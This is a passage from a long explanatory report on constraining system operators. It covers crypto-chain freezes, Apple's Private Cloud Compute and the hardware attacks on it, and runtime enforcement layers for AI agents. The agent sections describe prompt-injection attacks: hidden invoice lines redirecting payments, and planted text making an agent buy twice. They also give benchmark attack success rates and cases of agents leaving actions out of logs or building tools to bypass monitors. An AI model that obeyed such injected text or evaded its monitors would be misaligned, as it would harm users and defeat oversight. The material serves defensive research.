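Critics of these rescues argue that once people have seen an override work, the rule becomes a policy that lasts only as long as those in charge find it convenient. Michael Egorov, the founder of the trading service Curve, objected to the April freeze, arguing that a chain whose council can freeze anyone is not neutral infrastructure and that the next target might be a dissident or anyone named in a subpoena. Aryan Sheikhalian of the investment firm CMT Digital said of Sui that validators who freeze first and settle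 the rules later will face pressure to do it again in less clear cases.

Defenders reply that the power always existed and that using it openly is more honest than pretending it didn't exist. As the investor Haseeb Qureshi put it, "Decentralization is not a suicide pact." They see the need for many people to agree in public as the safeguard. Sheikhalian accepts this part of the argument and didn't regard the Sui vote as a threat to decentralisation, but he would have judged it differently if the validators had been obeying a government.

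The record supports the defenders on Ethereum and the critics on Arbitrum. Ethereum's fork took a month of public argument and split the community, and its users have refused every large request since, including some for far more money. On Arbitrum, an override needs only nine signatures and does not split the community. The council used this power again after six months, for less than half as much money and after hours of deliberation instead of days. Each freeze may have been right, but freezing looks more like a policy as it becomes quicker and easier to do.

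Openness also has less effect than the defenders suggest. Everyone could see the Steem takeover and the seizure that followed as they happened. The losing side got away because it could copy the chain, not because the public was watching. A collective override protects people best when the people who must agree are too many and too independent for one buyer or one court to reach, and when the minority can refuse to go along. Arbitrum publishes the names of its twelve council members, which helps voters hold them to account but also lets a court identify whom to serve with legal papers.

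## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: servers meant to be closed to their own staff

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI models in the cloud for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. In 2024, Apple promised that nobody but the user, not even its own engineers, can read what the user sends to PCC. It made this promise although it has no elected council or independent validators to stop it from changing how its servers behave.

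A model must read a request to answer it. Apple can run iMessage without being able to read the messages because its servers only pass them on, but a server that summarises an email needs the text. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a review from the week of Apple's announcement, judged them too slow for large models in the cloud. Apple therefore lets its servers decrypt the data and restricts what else can happen on them.

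Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that a server use personal data only to fulfil the user's request and keep none of it after returning the answer. Staff must have no way to see the data, even while repairing an outage. An attacker must not be able to single out one user's requests, and outside researchers must be able to verify all these guarantees.

### One request, from phone to server

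Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise an email. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, tested Apple's AI features on a Mac and found that proofreading ran on the device, while summarising used PCC. The device makes this choice in the background, and users cannot tell it to keep everything local. A request to PCC goes through these steps:

1. The phone takes a one-time token from a batch it obtained earlier. Apple issued the tokens with blind signatures, a method of signing something without seeing it. A token therefore proves that a phone may use the service without revealing whose phone it is.
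2. The phone contacts Apple through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, while Apple's servers do not see the address.
3. A load balancer, which spreads work among the servers, offers the phone a small group of them. It does not know who is asking.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate, which Apple issued for that machine's chip, and its attestation. The attested measurement of the server's software must match a release in a public transparency log.
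5. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed both checks can decrypt it. It sends nothing to a server running unlogged software.
6. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The key that decrypts requests stays in the server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that should prevent anyone from copying the key. The server runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add programs while it is running. The server also discards its random disk encryption keys at each restart, so any data left on the disk becomes unreadable.

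### No emergency entrance

Google's deployment check has a break-glass flag for outages, but Apple deliberately left such a route out of PCC. Administrators normally repair a distant server through a remote shell, a program that lets them type commands on it. During an outage, they could use it to copy user data, by accident or on purpose. PCC servers have no remote shell or debugging tools. They also have no general logging system, because ordinary logs can easily pick up pieces of users' requests. Only records in formats that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the machine.

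This makes the servers harder to run. Trail of Bits pointed out that Apple was giving up some of its ability to monitor them, which might make them less reliable. For example, the engineers responsible for a model may not notice that people have begun asking different kinds of questions and that its answers have become worse.

These restrictions offer little protection if somebody has tampered with the hardware. At the factory, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the server and activates a switch that detects if it is opened. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it against independent records while an outside observer monitors the process. The server must pass this inspection before it gets the certificate that phones check for.

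According to an audit report by EY (2026), issuing certificates requires a quorum of people from three Apple teams, and each server must pass five checks. The procedure resembles ICANN's key ceremonies, except that everyone who must approve works for Apple. EY concluded that Apple's controls over this process were effective from May 2025 to April 2026.

Apple publishes a new audit report every quarter, but these reports cover how it sets up and verifies the servers, not the AI services that run on them. EY did not examine physical security at the data centres where Apple rents space from other companies. A notice at the front bars readers outside a few specified groups from relying on the report, which limits its use as public evidence.

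### What researchers can inspect

In October 2024 Apple opened PCC to anyone who wanted to examine it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists what it provides:

- the software images of its releases, which researchers can compare with the log;
- the source code of some important parts, including those that check attestations and filter logs;
- a virtual test environment that runs the server software on a Mac, where researchers can modify it and look for faults;
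- rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws.

This is far more than xAI offered when it published Grok's prompts, because a user's phone enforces the link between the published software and the running server. But the log entry contains only a measurement, and Apple may take up to 90 days to release the software itself. A release that secretly kept user data could run for most of that time before outsiders could examine it, though they would then have evidence that would be hard for Apple to disown.

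Dittmar and colleagues also note that researchers cannot reproduce Apple's builds, so they cannot confirm that the published source code produced the binaries. Researchers have to analyse the binaries directly, without the internal names that would make this easier.

The researchers found discrepancies when they altered the tokens on their own devices and watched what Apple's live servers accepted. Apple's documentation describes a check that each one-time token derives from a longer-lived token from the same device, but the servers accepted a mixture of tokens from two devices. Some "one-time" tokens worked between two and five times. The servers also accepted a longer-lived token after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros, although the published source code contains a check for that signature.

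These gaps mainly weaken Apple's protection against people who overuse the service, and the experiments did not expose anyone's requests. But the gaps show that a logged release may not do everything described in the documentation.

### A flaw in the start-up software

Drinor Selmanaj, who founded the security company Sentry, found a more serious problem using Apple's own test environment. An attacker could make the first program that runs when a server starts write files where it should not. That program ran with full privileges before the server's normal protections were in place. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) recounts how Selmanaj used the flaw in the test environment to redirect operational data, including data about AI requests, to an outside machine. One function that should have validated the server's components was empty in the published source code.

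The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), describes a possible leak of sensitive information to an attacker "in a privileged network position" and names the release in which Apple fixed it. An intruder might reach such a position, but an operator's own staff are more likely to have it already. Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000, according to Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026). That was the maximum reward Apple had set in 2024 for obtaining user data from a privileged network position.

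Phones would have accepted servers with this flaw because the servers' software was genuine and in the log. Publishing the software let an outsider find the mistake and gave Apple a reason to pay for the report, though it did not prevent the mistake.

### The same photograph, with a copy kept

Software deliberately written to break a promise can also pass attestation. In September 2026 Apple announced a feature that uses PCC to turn a camera's raw data into a photograph with a verifiable origin. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) asked whether attestation could prove that the servers learn nothing from these pictures. They built a small simulation on their own machines with two versions of a photo-processing program and put both in the simulation's transparency log.

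Both versions passed the simulated phone's checks and returned identical files for 27 photographs. But the second version also saved a gradient, the set of numbers that tells a neural network how to adjust itself after seeing an example. In the kind of network they used, each saved number is the brightness of one pixel multiplied by a common factor, and the program saved the factor too. With three pixels and a factor of 0.4, the calculation looks like this:

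```
pixels:             0.2     0.5     0.9
saved numbers:      0.08    0.20    0.36
divided by 0.4:     0.2     0.5     0.9
```

Husain and Nguyen recovered a 64-by-64-pixel version of every photograph almost perfectly. A colour image of that size has 12,288 values, which take up 48 kilobytes at four bytes each. The saved gradient was about the same size and was in effect a copy of the image.

The experiment is not evidence that Apple does this, and it left out some of PCC's defences. On a real PCC server, the program would need a way to get the gradient past the filtered logs before a restart made the disk unreadable. A researcher might also find the extra code by examining the published software, but Husain and Nguyen warn that a neural network's weights can hide complicated behaviour that ordinary code inspection would miss. They recommend that Apple cut the program off from permanent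 storage and outside connections unless it needs them, and that independent reviewers verify this.

### What still rests on Apple

Trail of Bits thought the design excellent by the standards of conventional security. But it argued that attestation would give users only limited guarantees, because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". The review relied on Apple's announcement, and Apple has since answered some of its doubts by publishing software to inspect. The point about the keys still holds. If Apple's leadership decided to break the promise, or a government ordered it to, the company would have several ways to try:

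| What Apple could do | What might stop or expose it |
|---|---|
| Log a release that keeps user data | Researchers who examine the software, up to 90 days later |
| Issue a certificate to a machine that is not a genuine PCC server | The three Apple teams, the outside observer and the auditor |
| Build a chip that reports false measurements | Very little that outsiders could easily check |
| Send an iPhone software that skips the checks | Nothing in PCC, whose log covers the servers |
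| Show one phone a different version of the log | Independent witnesses, if any countersign the log, or a user who compares the phone's records with the public log |

As with browsers and certificate logs, the company being checked writes the software that does the checking. PCC therefore can't reassure someone who distrusts Apple's software, since that person's data could be at risk on the phone itself. For someone who already trusts Apple to make the phone, PCC greatly reduces the additional trust needed to use the cloud.

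The design protects better against rogue employees and thieves with stolen passwords than against Apple's leadership. Rogue employees and thieves can't log in to a running server, and if they install unlogged software on one, phones won't use it. The leadership could get around the restrictions, but most ways of doing so would either require several teams to cooperate or leave evidence outside the company.

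### From Apple's chips to Google's data centres

In 2024 PCC ran on servers Apple designed around its own chips. On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that its most demanding AI features would also use NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres. The new models draw on technology from Google's Gemini.

These servers rely on security features from three other companies. Intel's TDX runs a virtual machine, a simulated computer, in memory that the rest of the physical machine should be unable to read. NVIDIA provides similar protection for its graphics processors, which do most of the model's calculations. Google's Titan chip helps verify that the machine started correctly.

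Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the core requirements as "exactly the same". Apple still approves all the software, and its devices refuse to trust anything else. It also added safeguards for the new setting:

- It does not count on the virtual machine alone to keep out the software underneath. That software, too, must meet the rules on publication and privileged access. Google's Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe an open-source version made for this purpose.
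- An append-only ledger lists every Google machine in the PCC fleet, so that nobody can quietly add another.
- Where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation must rest on hardware from at least two independent makers.

The promise therefore stayed the same, but users now have to trust more companies to keep it. Google controls the buildings and the machines, and flaws in Intel's or NVIDIA's designs can affect Apple's customers. Apple also planned to phase in the protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

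PCC's services have also changed. ConductAtlas, which tracks revisions to companies' published documents, captured a 2026 version of Apple's security guide that lists an agent for longer conversations "with bounded cross-request state". An assistant has to remember something between messages to hold a conversation, but the original rule barred servers from keeping anything after each answer, and a limit on what they keep is harder to check than a ban.

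### Attacks with a circuit board

Before Apple announced the move, researchers had shown how to defeat some of the hardware protections it would use. In the autumn of 2025, they published three attacks called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to a server, because the attacker has to install a small circuit board between its memory and the rest of the machine.

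Trusted execution environments (TEEs) such as Intel's TDX encrypt the data they keep in memory. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory location in the same way every time. Someone watching the encrypted traffic can therefore see when a value repeats without being able to read it, and enough repetitions can reveal a secret. The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks exploit this by observing the traffic. Battering RAM, another attack, interferes with the memory's addressing so that data ends up where the attacker can use it.

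WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works with the newer DDR5, so it works against the latest protections from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reports that the circuit board for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000 to build from ordinary parts.

The TEE.fail attack extracted keys that Intel's hardware uses for attestation, and got around a recent AMD defence against this kind of eavesdropping. Stolen keys could also be used to defeat NVIDIA's attestation and run AI software without any TEE protection, according to The Hacker News (2025). For a distant user this may be worse than the theft of data from one server, because someone with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one, and the user's device has no way to detect this.

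Intel (2025) repeated that such physical attacks were out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. A real fix would require new encryption circuits inside the processor. Intel once sold a version of its technology for home computers that varied the encryption with every write and resisted this type of attack, but discontinued it, partly because it reduced performance. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

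Attackers do not always need physical access, either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from AMD's older Milan server processors with software alone. Attestation keys derive from that secret, so a machine can appear fully updated and still be insecure.

### When the attacker owns the building

Intel and AMD's position makes sense if the danger comes from hackers or other customers of the same cloud, since the provider's guards and cameras help keep them out of the data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a proposal for verifying where a protected machine is running, similarly assumes that the provider's physical infrastructure is trustworthy, although its software may be hostile.

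A system that is supposed to bind its operator cannot rely on that assumption, because the guards work for the operator. The operator can send a technician to the right server during routine maintenance, while a burglar might need weeks of planning to get an hour alone with it. The operator can also practise on as many identical machines as it likes. A company that spends billions on data centres can easily afford a $1,000 circuit board. A government that can give orders to the operator has the same advantages.

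Apple considered attackers with physical access when it designed PCC. Besides sealing the hardware, its main defense is to limit what an attacker gains by compromising one server. Suppose PCC has 10,000 servers and each phone encrypts its request to 50 of them at random. An attacker who controls one server can then decrypt at most 0.5% of requests, and cannot choose whose. This protects a particular dissident or executive well. It does less for users as a whole, because many requests contain names that would identify people once decrypted. An operator that had compromised every server could decrypt every request.

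The three attacks of 2025 targeted Intel and AMD processors, not Apple's chips, so they bear mainly on the part of PCC that runs at Google. Apple requires two hardware roots from independent makers there, so a stolen Intel key should not be enough by itself. The ledger should also make it harder to use a key taken from a machine outside the fleet. These defences look weaker against Google itself, because its staff can reach the machines and it makes Titan, which is sometimes one of the two hardware roots.

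### The British order

A government that can order the company to change the product may not need to attack the hardware. Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of its iCloud storage service, keeps encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data those keys protect.

In early 2025 Britain's Home Office secretly ordered Apple to maintain the ability to provide access to iCloud data, using a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The reported order covered users anywhere in the world, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. That February, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* concludes that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing it, although the details of the order remain secret.

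The government also tried to keep Apple's legal challenge secret. In April 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, refused to keep even the bare details secret, as 11KBW's *Julian Milford KC and Raphael Hogarth act for Apple* (2025) reports. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* covers the end of that first case.

The Home Office reportedly issued a second notice in the second half of 2025, this time limited to customers in Britain. CyberInsider reports that Apple complained to the tribunal about it in July 2026. The dispute was unresolved that August, according to Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* (2026). Privacy International has a parallel case against the use and secrecy of these notices.

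The encryption was not broken. Apple had no keys to hand over, so the government tried to stop it from offering a product without them. Although the reported British notices concern iCloud storage, a state could also order Apple to release PCC server software that keeps users' requests. Phones would accept that software once Apple had signed and logged it.

Secrecy would be harder in that case. British users could see that Advanced Data Protection was no longer available, and researchers could examine a new PCC release and ask what the extra code was for. But if Apple were ordered to alter the software on one suspect's iPhone, the change would not appear in PCC's log.

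## Enforcement layers for AI agents: who is bound, the agent or its operator?

Private Cloud Compute mainly answers requests, but an AI agent also acts on them. An agent can send an email, change a file or pay an invoice by calling a tool, which is a program that does one such job. Several recent designs put an enforcement layer between the agent and its tools to allow or refuse each action before it happens.

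AI agents need enforcement layers because nobody can rely on the model alone to follow the rules. For example, an invoice might contain a hidden line telling the agent to pay a different account, a trick called prompt injection. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that instructing an agent not to do something makes the action less likely but does not block it if the agent tries anyway.

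### Following one payment

Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices and decides to pay a supplier $4,000. In a typical design, the payment goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the layer a request that names the action, the supplier's account and the amount. It can't pay directly, because only the layer has the bank credentials.
2. The layer establishes which agent is asking. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, take the identity from the encrypted connection, because an agent could write any name into the request itself.
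3. An ordinary program, not an AI model, compares the request with the company's policy. The policy might say that the account must be on an approved list, that the agent may pay each invoice only once, and that a person must approve anything over $1,000.
4. The finance manager sees the account and the amount, and approves. The approval should cover only this payment and expire soon, unlike the signatures that the Drift attacker collected in advance.
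5. The layer pays the supplier and tells the agent.
6. The layer logs the request, the decision and the approval. Some designs do this before step 5.

An agent chooses its own actions, so it will sometimes attempt one that the policy's writers did not anticipate. Oswal and Cadeddu's layer refuses any such action and records its name, so staff can decide whether to allow it in future.

The layer constrains the agent only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent that can write code might build its own email tool and avoid the one the layer monitors. Designers therefore try to keep credentials and network access away from the agent.

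A finance director who wants to pay a friend's company can add it to the approved list, switch the enforcement layer off for an hour, or log in to the bank directly. A design can therefore stop the agent from bypassing the check without stopping its operator.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) explicitly distinguishes between binding the agent and binding its operator. Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on computers they own, and built a program called PunkGo to keep one. It stores actions in a Merkle tree, as certificate logs do, and agents cannot alter the log through PunkGo. But the computer's owner, or anyone else with full administrative access, could stop the program, edit its database and rebuild the tree. Zhang leaves that threat to future work. This weakness matters little if only the owner reads the log, but a client could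 not rely on it to learn what the owner's agent had done.

### Omega: keeping the cloud company out

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) treats one operator, the cloud company whose machines run the agent, as an adversary. The paper's platform, Omega, runs in a virtual machine protected by a trusted execution environment (TEE). An NVIDIA graphics processor in a similar protected mode runs the language model. If the hardware works as intended, the cloud company can switch Omega off but cannot read its data or secretly change its behaviour.

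Inside the virtual machine, the design has three levels of privilege. A small monitor at the top measures the other software as it starts. The policy engine and the rest of the platform run in the middle. The agents and the language model run at the bottom, where a compromised agent cannot reach the engine. Agents also have no direct network connection, so the platform must make each tool call for them.

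A policy can limit which tools an agent calls, what details it passes to them and how often it calls them. In one example, a user asks an agent to buy a guitar, and hidden text tells the agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs. The policy allows only one purchase, so the policy engine blocks the second.

Before sending anything private, the user's software checks an attestation of the hardware and the platform. It then sends the task and the user's policy over an encrypted channel. Omega returns the result with the relevant part of a tamper-evident log and a second attestation report. That report contains hashes of the model, the provider's policy, the user's policy, the input and the result.

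Bodea and colleagues tested the policy engine on five kinds of attack, using imitation tools and 20 user prompts for each kind. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without a policy and in none with one. In one kind of attack, hidden text instructs the agent to add 1,000 to a transfer of $125. The policy only requires the user to confirm that transfer, so stopping the attack depends on the user.

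Blocking an attack does not always mean the agent completes its task. The best of the three models made the right tool call 99% of the time without an attack and 71.2% of the time under attack. With the policy on, its rate under attack rose to 81%, because some refusals led the agent to try again and make the right call.

The researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies to stop them, so the zeros show that the engine enforces a well-fitted rule, not that a company would think of the rule beforehand. The prototype did not yet have the separation between privilege levels that is supposed to keep a hostile agent away from the policy engine, and the researchers ran their tests without the measured start-up. Omega treats physical attacks as out of scope, as the processor makers do, even though the cloud company owns the building that houses the machines.

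### Who may change the policy?

An agent's provider registers a baseline policy for it, and each user can add another. Omega's maintainers can change the engine that interprets both policies. A new engine would change the platform's measurements, so a user who checks them before sending a task could notice the change.

The cloud company should not be able to secretly weaken a user's policy, because the user's software sends the policy encrypted and gets its hash back. The provider can replace its own policy in the registry. The user would then receive a different hash, but only with the result, after the agent has acted. This may be soon enough for a document summary but is too late for a payment, so a careful user would put the payment limit in their own policy.

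Users also can't tell from a changed hash what changed, so someone would have to publish the text of each policy, as Apple publishes its server software.

The user may not be the person who needs protection. If the company with the invoice agent ran it on Omega, the company would be both the provider and the user. It would receive the attestation reports, but its suppliers and shareholders would receive nothing. Omega would then protect the company from the cloud provider and from its own agent, but would put no new limits on the company's management.

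In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), a company that receives a request from another company's agent compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions. In a simulation, this check stopped every attempt to substitute a different model or use an altered system prompt. Without it, every model substitution succeeded, and only 27% of the attempts with altered prompts failed, because the model itself refused to comply.

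However, the calling company supplies the approved versions. Its partner could notice an employee's unauthorized edit to a prompt, like the one made to Grok's, but not that the company's leadership had approved a bad prompt. The simulation also compared the versions inside a single program, so it did not test whether a dishonest company could misreport what its agent was running.

### Storing the evidence before the action

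If an administrator switches off a log before acting, the log is authentic but incomplete. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) closes this gap for agents by requiring each action to be recorded before it runs. The enforcement layer stores an entry with the proposed action, its details, the agent's authority and the policy version. If it cannot reach the log store, it refuses the action. The entry shows only that the layer allowed the action. For a payment, a company would need another entry to show whether the bank accepted it.

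The entries form a hash chain, but someone could still cut entries off the end, so Muruaga recommends regularly publishing the latest hash.

The layer also records what the agent has done during a session. An agent with permission to read confidential files and email outsiders can leak a file by doing both. Muruaga's policies list forbidden combinations. For example, once the agent has read a confidential file, the layer blocks it from emailing outsiders for the rest of the session. The policies also cover longer sequences, because an agent could copy the file into a harmless-looking document before sending it.

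Muruaga tested the layer on three public collections of attacks. In AgentDojo, each test pairs a user's task with a planted attack. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one in 609 of these pairs, so the results measure the layer and not the model's ability to resist the attack. For InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and Agent Security Bench, or ASB (400 cases), a program worked through fixed scenarios and checked whether the layer would refuse the attack.

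| Collection | Aim of the attack | Success without the layer | Success with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Send out data or money | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Delete something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Alter bookings or other records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent | Steal data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Do direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
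| ASB | Disrupt the system (200 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| ASB | Act stealthily (200 cases) | 100% | 30% |

The zeros depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent policy, data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. In AgentDojo, 18 attacks got past the layer. Four were able to delete files because the policy did not forbid deleting after reading. The other 14 used the same kind of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event when the task also involved one. The ASB attacks that got through used two data-export tools that the test had classified as writing tools.

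The 60.4% in the table is for attacks at the limit of what the layer is designed to handle, which need only one action of a kind the agent is allowed to take. In the payment example, the layer would check that the agent may make transfers but not that the account number belongs to the supplier. Omega's policies can check such details, so combining the two designs could be useful. An attacker could also have the agent read a file in one session and send it in the next, because the layer does not keep its memory between sessions.

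Across 949 AgentDojo pairs, the enforcement layer lowered the share of users' tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points. The drop was 8.6 points when the experiment simulated a person approving the actions that needed approval.

Muruaga assumes that no attacker can compromise the policy engine, the evidence store or the signing keys. In an ordinary company, the operator runs all three, so the design does not address an operator who edits the policy. All of its results come from benchmarks, with no data from a company using it.

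### A valid log with an email missing

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks what evidence would settle a company's claim that "a person approves every external email". The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, and the first of these duties will apply from December 2027. But according to Zhao, the Act does not specify which records would settle such a claim.

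Zhao works through an invented case. An agent's March log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The company's mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, lists four such emails from the same account.

Perhaps the log once contained the fourth email, and somebody deleted the entry, recomputed the chain and signed it again. A checkpoint, an earlier hash of the log held by another party, would expose this. Or perhaps nobody ever logged the email. A checkpoint is useless then, because the chain has no gap where a missing entry should be. Only a second record, which the agent does not write, can reveal the omission. (It is also possible that a person sent the email from the agent's account, so the mismatch starts an investigation and does not finish it.)

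A more sophisticated signature would not help. Suppose the agent sends emails A and B in March, both with approval. Now suppose it also sends C without approval and leaves C out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict. If the auditor confirms the company's claim, that verdict is wrong in the second case.

Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on the log that an agent's software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

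Another email in Zhao's example has an entry showing that a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window. But the company's authorisation server, which logs approvals for particular recipients and attachments, has no approval recorded for this email. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every email in the gateway's log with an approval.

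In this example, the gateway and the authorisation server belong to other teams in the same company. That separation is enough to catch violations by the agent or the staff who run it, but to bind the company's leadership, the second record has to come from outside the company. For payments, the bank usually keeps such a record already.

Oswal and Cadeddu's layer is one of the few such systems in real use, running in a small number of private pilots. Customers can export their records and verify them without contacting the vendor. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the history. Regular exports serve as checkpoints, because anyone who had kept an earlier one could prove the rewrite.

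The paper reports no measured results from the pilots, but it describes some problems that arose while building the system. A component meant to verify the records checked nothing for fifty days but still reported that it was ready, because it counted the absence of errors as success. The layer also refuses every action when it is unavailable, so an outage stops every agent that depends on it.

### What a signed log cannot show about the machine

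Even a complete log comes from software that the operator controls. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, gives the example of a company that promises to run a particular audited model but secretly switches to another. Its records could still be well formed and correctly signed, because a signature shows that some program had the key, but not which program it was or which model it used.

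Sokolov proposes tying each record to an attestation. A security chip holds the measurements, which would ideally include the model itself. When the agent acts, an outside verifier supplies a fresh random number, and the chip signs its measurements together with a hash of the action's outcome and that number. This prevents the operator from attaching the signed statement to a different outcome or reusing one from before a change of model.

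Sokolov tested four cases. An honest record passed. A changed model measurement produced a mismatch, an old statement failed because its random number was out of date, and a forged outcome failed the signature check. Sokolov emulated the chip in software and used a short stand-in value for the model, so the experiment shows that the procedure works as designed, but not that a real machine would resist tampering by its owner.

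Even on real hardware, the verifier usually could not rerun the model to confirm that it would give the same answer, because a language model's output is often partly random. As with other attestation, users would also have to trust the chip's maker and the verifier.

### An agent that held its own passwords

An operator who has an agent's passwords can act in its place, whatever the enforcement layer does. In 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and from Flashbots, which develops Ethereum technology, tried to lock themselves out of their agent's accounts. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes the agent, TEE_HEE, which had its own X account and Ethereum wallet. It went live on 29 October, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*.

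The developers wanted to prove that nobody was secretly writing the agent's posts. A promise to forget a password is worth little, since nobody can check it. The wallet was easy, because the program could generate the key inside a TEE and never release it. The X account was harder, because people already knew its password:

1. The developers gave the program the password to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, then replaced the password with one it had generated inside the TEE.
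2. It logged in to X and changed that password too. It linked the X account to the email address it now controlled and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. The hardware signed an attestation that included the name of the X account. Anyone could rebuild the published code and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. (The announcement still has "TODO" where some of the links to this material should be.)

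The program then posted every 30 minutes. After seven days, it was to print the passwords to a log the developers could read, so they could recover the account or pass it to another agent.

If the TEE was secure and the code contained no hidden bypass, the developers could not post as the agent or delete its posts during that week. This was stronger evidence than xAI gave about Grok's prompts, but it did not establish who composed the posts, because the language model ran outside the TEE. The program sent its queries through OpenRouter, a service the developers acknowledged trusting to run the model faithfully. The developers could still switch off the machine at any time, and X could presumably suspend the account.

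This arrangement bound the operator but barely restricted the agent. If TEE_HEE had posted something defamatory on the second day, the developers could have cut the power to stop further posts, but they could not have removed that one. Their override took effect on a fixed date, announced in advance, that no one could bring forward. If the machine had failed before then, the only copy of the passwords might have been lost.

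A company could combine this idea with an enforcement layer by keeping its bank credentials in a TEE, together with a payment policy that nobody can change without notice. Neither the agent nor the finance director could then use those credentials to pay an account not on the policy's approved list. But the company would still own the bank account, and the director could ask the bank for new credentials. The company itself would be bound only if the bank agreed to refuse such a request.

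### Approval by people and by AI models

Most of these designs send the riskiest actions to a person for approval, which is slow. If a company runs 200 agents, each agent asks for approval 30 times an hour, and each review takes one minute, the company needs 100 people reviewing constantly. Kaptein and colleagues expect reviewers under such pressure to approve requests without really checking them. A reviewer may also lack context, approving an ordinary email to a supplier without knowing that the agent read a restricted file an hour earlier. Their conceptual paper, which reports no experiments, concludes that a policy should decide when to ask a person and what to show them.

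Other AI models could do the reviewing far more cheaply, and a company might require, say, three of them to agree. But three copies of one model are much less independent than three people. They have had the same training, so if they read the same request, a hidden sentence that misleads one will probably mislead the others. Bybit's signers had a similar problem, since they all looked at the same false page.

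Reviewers built on different models would probably share fewer mistakes. Nguyen and Husain found that one model refused an attack that another carried out, though they tested the models as agents, not as reviewers. But models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text, so their errors may not be independent. Giving the reviewers different material might help more. If one model reads the invoice and another sees only the supplier's payment history, a line hidden in the invoice can mislead only the first.

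A panel of AI reviewers does not bind the operator that runs it, because the operator chooses the models, writes their instructions and can resubmit a request until it passes. If a reviewer refuses, the operator can replace it by editing a line in a settings file, which is easier than replacing an employee. The panel would constrain the operator only if an outside body ran some of the reviewers and held a key required for the action to go ahead.

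In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) suggests collecting facts from separate sources instead of more opinions about the same request. For instance, before an agent can prescribe a controlled drug, it must obtain signed statements from a patient-records system, a drug-interaction service and a source that confirms the prescriber's licence. A central hub issues a random identifier for each request, and every statement must include it, so the agent cannot reuse evidence from another patient. The hub checks the signatures and expiry times, applies a fixed policy and then either issues the prescription itself or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission, so the agent never has a general power to prescribe.

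This is a proof of concept, and Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a source can sign something false and that an agent can pursue a harmful plan through steps that each have proper evidence. The method could bind an operator if the sources are outside bodies that would not lie for the operator. But the hub's operator writes the policy and decides whose keys to accept. It could register its own key under the licensing authority's name, and outsiders would have trouble noticing unless the list of keys was public.

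## Rules built into AI chips: proposals to bind the owners of computing power

Whoever owns a computer can replace the enforcement layer that runs on it. Some researchers therefore propose building the rules into the hardware, so that an AI chip will not run a forbidden job even if its owner wants it to. Chips are a practical place for such rules because training an advanced model takes very many of them and only a few companies can make them.

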